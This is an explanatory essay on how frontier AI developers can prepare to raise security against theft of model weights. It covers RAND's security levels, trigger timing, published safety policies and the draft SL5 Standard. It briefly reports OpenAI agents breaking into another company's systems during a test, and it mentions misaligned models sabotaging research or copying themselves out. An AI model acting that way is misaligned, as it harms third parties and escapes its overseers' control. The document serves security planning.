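# Preparing frontier AI developers to raise their security quickly

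## Security levels and what it means to be ready for a higher one

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. The level of protection these models need against theft changes as they improve. Protection that is adequate for a chatbot may be far too weak for a model that can find unknown flaws in software or do much of the work of AI research. The strongest protection takes years to build from scratch, but a new model can need it within months. Security readiness means doing the slow parts of that work early, so that the developer can finish the rest quickly when necessary.

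### Model weights and who might steal them

A developer most needs to guard its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that hold the model's abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research organization RAND, focuses on them because they are the end product of everything expensive in AI development. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not including the research behind them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which the weights may reveal) and computers to run it on. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per 750 words or so.

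Weights are also easier to defend than most of an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but not weights, which take up terabytes. Because the file is so large and few of the people who use a model need all of it, a company can keep it on a small number of machines and make copying slow and easy to notice.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model, though. The stolen copy runs on the thief's own computers, where the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off, and the thief can pass on further copies. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model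 in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of outright theft of model weights as of December 2025. This offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Attackers of this kind also usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

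Possible thieves include criminals, rival companies, employees and governments. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) recalled a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on the company's chip designs. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had copied abilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It doesn't require a copy of the weights, so the warning is stronger evidence that rivals want these abilities than that they have stolen weights.

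Governments have far greater resources. RAND cited a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a claim that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on cyber operations. Thiergart added that a state might want to sabotage a model even if it already had an equally good one, because a setback just as AI starts to speed up AI research could be permanent.

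### RAND's scale

RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the skill, money and access behind them. It defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5), so a system at SL3, for example, should stop an OC3 attack. Each capacity includes everything that weaker attackers can do, and each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
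|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login; access logs for sensitive data; basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; a program against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
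| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing (hardware that shields data during processing, even from the machine's operator); four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weight storage with no network connection to the outside; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

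SL4 and SL5 differ less in who the attackers are than in how much they want the model. OC4 covers operations that its institutions can each mount more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few that a leading state gives its highest priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the highest level, describes the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with access that their state has built up over decades. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

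To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways someone might get at the weights, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to tampered supplies, bribery and armed break-ins. An attack vector made the list if there was public evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against a typical technology company with ordinary defenses.

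Those scores largely determined the security level of each defense. A defense belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack it counters. If an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defense against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes are like this, likely out of reach for criminals but open to states, and a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND also stressed that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a well-secured network does little good if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server.

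The scores summarize expert opinion, and the experts disagreed more at the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over a few measures and over whether the whole level should be slightly stricter or looser. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what could work at all. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

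Experts also disagreed on two narrower questions that matter a good deal to anyone planning an upgrade. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights very useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly hurt legitimate work. Almost everyone agreed on the value of sound, modern security foundations and of confidential computing. RAND judged confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

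Past attacks lend support to the pessimists about OC5. RAND's own list of victims includes US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear program, neither of which neglected security. These cases prove that determined states sometimes get through, but not that defenses make no difference to how often they succeed, how long they need or what they must spend. Thiergart, who wants developers to aim for SL5, argued in part that strong security would at least make attacks much more expensive. A developer should therefore treat the SL5 measures as the best available guess at what might work, knowing that it could adopt all of them and still lose its weights.

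RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) renames the original levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, though the older names remain in common use. It also adds a parallel set of levels for the techniques behind a model, which are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads. A company could reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales.

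### Where developers stand

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the equipment needed did not exist, notably sealed devices that would run a model without exposing its weights. RAND expected some of the work to take years and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

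Nobody publishes an official security rating for each company, so current levels can only be estimated. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on SL4 and some far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts them broadly at SL3. It says Anthropic has one SL4 measure, which allows only approved programs to run. It says Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but that these limits fall short of SL4 because they work through the network rather than through hardware.

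The most recent estimate is slightly lower. In December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

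That is a fair complaint about method, but Anthropic's own account supports the same conclusion. In a risk report in August 2026, the company placed two kinds of attacker outside the scope of its safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about). It added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against these attackers. This admission deserves the most weight of all this evidence because it comes from people who can see the systems and have strong reasons to present them well. It also fits Rosen's description, because SL3 is the level at which RAND expects a company to cope with insiders.

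Recent break-ins are weaker evidence. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026), and such programs exist to find holes. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given a contractor. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights. Still, neither episode required a state's resources, and both suggest that developers have work to do well below SL5.

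A company's security can also be too uneven for a single level to describe. It can have one or two SL4 measures in place while still lacking parts of SL3. Because an attacker needs only one open route, those gaps matter more than the company's strongest measure.

### What readiness adds

All of these estimates concern the security a company has now, not how long it would take to get more. Suppose two developers are both at SL3, but only one has put up a shielded building, ordered chips with the right protections and vetted a core group of staff. That developer still runs its models in the ordinary way, so both are equally easy to steal from today. If both learn tomorrow that they need SL5, the first might reach it within the year, while the second would still not have a shielded building.

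A developer is ready for a security level if it has done enough in advance to put that level in force within a stated number of months. Without that number, "ready for SL4" means very little, since any rich company could presumably get there eventually.

Four more terms make the idea precise enough to plan with:

- Activation time runs from the decision to raise security until the higher level is working and tested. Equipment that is installed but untried does not count.
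- Warning time runs from the first sign that a company will need a higher level until the moment it does need it.
- A trigger is the finding or event that obliges the developer to start, such as a test result that takes a model past a danger threshold in the company's own policy.
- A long-lead measure is one that takes too long to start after the trigger. Buildings and new chip features are the usual examples.

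Warning time and activation time start at different moments, and it is easy to forget the gap between them. Write W for the warning time, A for the activation time and D for the delay between the first sign and the decision to act. The higher level arrives in time only if

D + A ≤ W.

A company with nine months of warning and an activation time of six months has three months to decide whether to start. If its managers spend five months arguing over ambiguous test results, the model will be underprotected for two months.

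Different teams can work in parallel, so activation time (A) can be shorter than the combined length of the remaining jobs, but it cannot be shorter than the longest one. If a company still has to complete twenty three-month tasks and a building that takes two years, its activation time is at least two years, however many people it hires for the twenty tasks. Whether a job counts as long-lead therefore depends on the deadline. An eight-month job is a long-lead measure for a company that expects six months between trigger and need, but an ordinary one for a company that expects a year.

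### An option on SL5

The most developed attempt to create this kind of readiness is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that Thiergart leads with Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology. It started in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and people with government experience. The draft standard acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but cautions that this does not imply their endorsement.

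According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force aims to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within the next few years, so that any of them could activate it three to six months after deciding to. The draft standard of March 2026 allows until 2028 or 2029 to build the option, and six months to activate it once a company decides to. This first draft covers only requirements with long lead times, because a company cannot add those at short notice.

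One reason to prepare the option of moving to SL5, rather than adopt it immediately, is that SL5 was not yet available to adopt. The other is the burden it would place on developers. Thiergart argued in her talk that government-style security would slow AI companies too much. Official US clearances take too long, and much of the technical staff is foreign. Dividing information into sealed compartments, as secret programs do, would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers want to move to the desert to live beside a data center. She also left open whether a developer could keep serving customers from an SL5 system. A company that accepted these burdens early and alone would fall behind its competitors.

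Another reason to wait is that isolation becomes more worthwhile later. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. They reason that a model's value at that point comes increasingly from work inside the company rather than from selling access, so isolation sacrifices less of that value just as theft becomes more damaging.

An option to adopt SL5 protects nothing until the company uses it. Moving to SL5 in 2028 would not undo a theft of weights in 2027, and an intruder who got in before the move may still be inside afterward. The decision may also be no easier later. Competitive pressure is a large part of why companies would rather hold an option than adopt SL5 immediately, and that pressure will probably be stronger when they have to choose.

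These are good reasons not to let preparation replace better security now, but weaker reasons to drop the option, because the likely alternative is having no SL5 at all when it matters. The SL5 Task Force expects that on the present path developers will automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. In 2024, RAND advised companies in general to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but made an exception for any company that might have to climb several levels within a few years. It advised such a company to identify the higher-level measures that cannot be rushed and start on them while still completing the lower levels. For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly recommend that a company that thinks it may one day need the top two levels plan its buildings, personnel programs and supplier checks now, even if full protection is years away.

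## Choosing the trigger and working out how much time it leaves

A developer that needs six months to raise its security needs a trigger that comes at least six months before the higher security is required, and its managers have to be able to recognize that trigger. The natural place to look for one is in the safety policies that the largest developers publish, as laws such as California's SB 53 now require. These policies name abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe the protection such a model should have, but they differ widely in how firmly they promise that protection.

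### What the published policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets four thresholds, two of which matter most for theft. The novel weapons threshold covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of the few world-leading specialists it would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The automated research threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider that threshold crossed if AI progress reached twice its fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to speed up further.

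For each threshold, the policy distinguishes Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At both of these thresholds, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plans are weaker and don't name a RAND level. For novel weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which it calls ASL-3, and extend them to more uses. For automated research, it will complete ambitious research projects on security, and log and analyze all its critical development work.

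Anthropic introduced this split in version 3.0, in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

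For security, how strong this argument is depends on who is ahead. If a rival has an equally capable model that is easy to steal, a state can steal that model instead, so SL4 at Anthropic would be a heavy burden and prevent little. If Anthropic is well ahead, its own security largely determines whether a thief gets those abilities. The policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the automated research threshold, it commits to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also commits to match its competitors if all of them can make such an argument. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

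Anthropic sets dated security goals in a separate document, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The largest goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 1, 2027. Another is to have central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to check them for signs of theft or sabotage. The policy describes the roadmap's contents as public goals rather than hard commitments, and at least one date has moved. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on extreme security from May 15 to September 30 to free people for the broader improvements.

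The roadmap also says that models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, Anthropic could meet its main security goal several months after it has the model that most needs protecting.

Readers disagree about how much this binds Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts pursuing the roadmap's goals as a commitment that applies whatever competitors do. The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. Both readings fit the text. Anthropic has committed to work toward better security, but not to have SL4 in place by the time its models cross either threshold.

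OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is firmer but less specific. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger. In AI self-improvement, this means helping OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by speeding up AI progress fivefold for several months.

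A High finding requires security practices including layered defenses, strictly limited access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. The framework links these practices to general standards such as ISO 27001 but gives no RAND level. The practices look closer to SL2 or SL3 than to SL4, since none of them requires hardware limits on outgoing data.

After a Critical finding, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain that standard. Writing requirements after the trigger lengthens a company's activation time, and a halt doesn't protect weights that already exist. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then say so publicly, stay more protective than that competitor and judge that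 the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. It was still working on rules for training runs in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google recommends these levels for the industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. It also sets alert thresholds in its tests, low enough to give warning that a model may reach the dangerous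 level before the next round of testing.

| Developer | Finding | Security it calls for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models can stand in for scarce experts on novel weapons | Present protections, extended to more uses | Company plan |
| | | About SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic | Models automate or dramatically accelerate research | Security research projects; monitoring of all critical development work | Company plan, through roadmap goals |
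| | | About SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI | High | A list of practices, with no RAND level | Commitment |
| OpenAI | Critical | A standard still to be specified | Commitment to halt development until then |
| Google DeepMind | Serious help with biological or cyber attacks | About SL2 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially accelerated | About SL3 | Recommendation |
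| Google DeepMind | Any AI research team's work fully automated | About SL4 | Recommendation |

None of the three policies calls for SL5 at any threshold. Anthropic's aims come closest. Once AI research is automated, it wants to stop even thieves backed by top-tier states, but it expects SL4 to be roughly enough. A model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for a leading state's highest-priority operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop. A company that wants the option of SL5 will therefore have to write its own trigger.

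### Counting back from the danger level

To check whether decision time plus activation time fits within the warning time (D + A ≤ W), a company needs some idea of how quickly its models will get from the trigger to the level that worries it.

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, publishes one measure of that speed, called the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

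Suppose a company decides it will need a higher security level once its models have a time horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of work. It could set its trigger at a quarter of that, 40 hours. The time horizon would then have to double twice to reach 160 hours, which gives 7.2 months of warning. If managers take one month to decide, 6.2 months remain, which is enough for a six-month activation.

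If the company sets the trigger at half the level, 80 hours, it has one doubling left, or 3.6 months. If it then takes a month to decide, 2.6 months remain, which is too short even for a three-month activation.

The same reasoning works in reverse. If T is the doubling time, the trigger has to be no higher than this fraction of the worrying level:

2^(−(D + A)/T).

If the company takes one month to decide and six to activate a measure, the fraction is about 26 percent. If the measure is a building that takes two years, the fraction is 0.8 percent, or about 1.3 hours in this example. The best models reached that level in 2025, so no useful trigger remains for a measure that slow, and the company has to begin without one.

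Even the plan that passes has a margin of only 0.2 months, or about six days. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 3.6 would eliminate it, and estimates have moved by more than that within a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. A company that planned with that figure would have expected 8.6 months from the quarter-level trigger, 1.4 months more than under the November estimate. Part of the difference may come from METR's newer and harder tasks, but companies have to plan before they know. It would be safer to use a doubling time somewhat shorter than the best estimate.

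The calculation also assumes that the company notices the crossing on the day it happens. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed up to six months between comprehensive assessments, double the earlier interval, because the shorter one had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. A model that passed the trigger just after such an assessment could go unnoticed for six of the 7.2 months available. Models also improve in jumps. If one model has a horizon of 35 hours and the next has 90, the company passes both triggers at once.

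For this reason, developers should test models during training rather than wait for a release. METR's estimate comes from public models, but a thief inside the network can take an unreleased one, so the time left to raise security depends on the strongest model the developer holds.

### Why a time horizon is only a rough stand-in

Time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, and only on a particular set of tasks. It doesn't measure how much harm a thief could do with the model. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only a model that occasionally succeeds, while a company delegating its research to a model would want it to be much more reliable.

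The tasks are narrow. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers have concentrated on coding, so progress there may be faster than elsewhere. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a very long time horizon on software and still be a poor substitute for a research team.

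A model may also become dangerous in biology or in finding software flaws well before its general time horizon looks alarming. In January 2026, METR's test suite had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. Once a model passes nearly every task, the suite can no longer measure how far past the trigger the model is.

A company can still use the doubling time to judge roughly how many months it has. For the trigger, it needs tests of the abilities that worry it, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws, along with evidence from its own operations. That evidence could include a plan to let a model do large-scale research without human supervision. Anthropic's policy already requires the company's published risk reports to cover any internal model used this way. Such a plan is a useful trigger because managers know when they are about to start the research and can postpone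 it until the protection is ready.

### When nobody can tell whether the trigger has been reached

Anthropic's automated research threshold shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in a note on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been reached was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic has since rewritten the definition more than once. The July version excludes cases in which AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons.

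In November 2026, METR published an investigation conducted with unusual access to the company. Its main finding, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. This estimate roughly matches the threshold, which is also a doubling, but the uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times includes values well below and well above it.

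That same week, Anthropic said in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. Outsiders would struggle to settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

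Cotra's reading seems reasonable, but the policy also requires that the trend look likely to accelerate further, and people can honestly disagree about that. For security planning, that disagreement is reason enough to start, because a company that waits until everyone agrees that progress has doubled will use up its warning time arguing.

A better rule is to act once the company can no longer exclude the possibility that a model has reached the threshold. Its staff then have to show that the model is below the threshold, rather than that it is above. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company doing this in August 2026, when it tightened security around its Astra model because it could not exclude a Critical finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding less than four weeks later. In the worked example above, four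 weeks is nearly all the time allowed for deciding.

### Triggers that come from outside

Some reasons to raise security have nothing to do with what a model can do:

- An attempted theft shows that someone already wants the weights enough to try. It gives little or no warning, since skilled intruders often stay hidden for years and the attempt that a company notices may not be the first.
- An intelligence agency may warn that a state is planning an operation. Such warnings can arrive earlier, but the evidence may be secret, so somebody with the necessary clearance must be able to see it and vouch for it to colleagues who can't.
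- A government may ask a developer to protect a model more strongly without giving its full reasons. The company should know beforehand which officials can make such a request and whether it would treat the request as binding.

A theft from a competitor should also count as a trigger, because methods that worked against a company with similar systems and suppliers may well work again.

A long activation can't be the only response to any of these. The company also needs measures that take hours, such as suspending most people's access to the weights, replacing passwords and keys, and cutting connections to outside networks. These limit the immediate damage while the slower upgrade begins. OpenAI acted that quickly after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. It immediately paused some of the work on its research computers that could reach the internet, then restored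 it piece by piece under tighter controls. The concern in that incident was what a model might do to others, but suspected theft of the weights would call for much the same immediate response.

### False alarms and who decides

An earlier trigger gives the company more time but produces more false alarms. Progress might slow between 40 and 160 hours, or a 160-hour model might turn out less dangerous than the company feared. The company has to decide how many times it would accept starting to raise security unnecessarily in order to avoid starting too late once.

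Let p be the probability that the company will need the higher security level on the expected date, L the loss if the upgrade is late, and C the cost of starting an upgrade that turns out to be unnecessary. If starting would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. With invented figures of $5 billion for L and $50 million for C, a company should start at any probability above 1 percent. L is much larger than C because stolen weights can't be recovered, while a company can cancel an upgrade it doesn't need.

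This reasoning has limits, because staff who have twice moved into a locked-down network for no reason will resist the third time, and a developer that repeatedly slows its research may fall behind less careful ones. Using two triggers can reduce these problems. At a quarter of the worrying level, the developer starts the work that disturbs few people, such as installing and testing equipment. At half that level, it checks the evidence again and either cancels or begins the disruptive part, which must then take no more than 2.6 months. Anthropic's policy similarly says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding measures.

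Someone must also have the authority to start. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments and the resulting development plans. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group can't delay a decision by withholding its advice, and OpenAI has a faster process for urgent risks.

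These arrangements let a chief executive who wants to act quickly do so. They help less when the chief executive doesn't want to act, and the chief executive also answers for delayed products and lost revenue. A safer arrangement would let the head of security start the cheap, reversible steps without the chief executive's approval. The disruptive steps would still need that approval, but with a deadline. If nobody had shown within a month that the alarm was false, the upgrade would go ahead, and stopping it would require a written decision that the board sees.

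OpenAI already uses a rule of this kind on a much shorter timescale. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about a model's behavior, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. An equivalent rule for security upgrades would set D by limiting how long managers may argue, so the developer would no longer have to guess it.

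## Sorting security measures by how long they take

Once a developer has chosen a target level and an activation time, it has to decide which work to begin before any trigger. RAND advised starting the slow measures of higher levels alongside the measures of lower levels, but it grouped measures by attacker, not by how long they take. SL5, for example, adds 17 measures to those of SL4. One is a rule that security takes priority over keeping systems running, which managers could adopt in a day. Another is to use only hardware that the company develops itself or buys from an extremely reliable source, which could take years.

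To turn a target level into a work plan, the company has to list the measures it lacks, estimate how long each one takes and note which ones depend on other measures. It then starts early on any it could not finish within the activation time.

### Making the list

The list covers every measure the company needs to get from its present security to its target. A company at SL3 that wants SL5 has to list the SL4 measures too, along with any SL3 measures it never finished.

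The company should first decide what the protected system has to do, since each function it drops leaves fewer security measures to carry out. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, planned a data center this way, assuming the attacker was a state. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps the data center carries out, and cut those it didn't need. Their design had fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and its work could tolerate delays and interruptions. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside."

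Few developers could do all their work in a place like that, because research code changes constantly and customers expect quick answers. The exercise is still worth doing early. For instance, a company that decides its protected site will never serve customers can leave out the equipment needed for customer traffic.

General security standards are an incomplete checklist for AI developers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used ones and found that they were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints, which a long training run saves so that it can restart after a failure. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has a copy of the model. The think tank suggested adapting a proven catalogue of controls to AI rather than starting over, since many existing controls still apply.

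For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were more specific than RAND about which measures are slow. The slow measures at their fourth level include shielding against radio signals, sensors around the site, rooms that outsiders can't see or hear into, and staff programs such as travel rules and screening people as they leave. The fifth level adds official approval of the buildings, separate purchasing channels for different secret projects, and a reorganization so that nobody works on two of the most sensitive projects at once.

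The experts they consulted disagreed about some of the slowest measures. Several with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential for defending against states. A developer therefore has to make one of its most disputed decisions first, because if it waits for the experts to agree about shielded buildings, it may not have time to build one.

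### The SL5 Standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to identify the slow measures. It is a control overlay, a list of additions and changes that adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. This overlay adapts SP 800-53, the catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

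Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control requires entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses, and the SL5 Standard specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. For other controls, it keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance for AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organizations already use the catalogue, and because an overlay shows what SL5 requires beyond existing practice.

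The draft has 43 controls in 10 of NIST's families:

| Family | Controls | Main subjects in the SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolating the weights, limiting outgoing data, encryption |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Checking suppliers and parts |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security requirements for suppliers and what they build |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Authorized code on AI chips, harmful content in incoming data |
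| Access control | 4 | Approval by two people, screening of outside data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances, escorts, radio shielding |
| Personnel security | 3 | Ranking jobs by sensitivity, vetting, staff agreements |
| Configuration management | 1 | Running only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that can prove their identity |
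| Program management | 1 | A program against insider threats |

The number of controls in a family is a poor guide to how much work it involves. Physical protection has only three, but the draft also has a separate chapter on constructing secure facilities, for which NIST's catalogue has no direct equivalent. Constructing a single shielded building could easily take longer than implementing all nine supply chain controls. Of the 43 controls in the table, 14 are in the supply chain and acquisition families, which depend on other companies, so a developer can't speed up that work just by hiring more staff.

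The draft is limited to measures that companies must plan years ahead, but Thiergart and colleagues gave no duration for any control, and some look much slower than others. Chip features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts. Lawyers could probably draft the staff agreements in a few weeks, and the draft presumably includes them because they belong to a vetting program that takes longer. A company can use the draft to see what to start early, but has to work out for itself how early.

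A company with all 43 controls in place would still not be at SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the controls in existing high-security standards and SL5 needs those too. Later versions will show how SL5 relates to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, and to the standards behind it. Thiergart and colleagues also postponed measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, such as a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect many of the defenses against states to help against misaligned AI too.

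Some of the draft's open questions affect work that has to start soon. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems that use the weights run, needs its own racks, room or building. They also don't know whether suitable AI chips will be available in time. A company that orders a building before the first question is answered can either build for the strictest requirement, at extra cost, or risk rebuilding later.

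### NIST's work on AI

NIST is preparing its own overlays in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The overlays will cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The developers' overlay is the most relevant here but is still in preparation. NIST has published a concept paper for the project and an outline of the predictive AI overlay.

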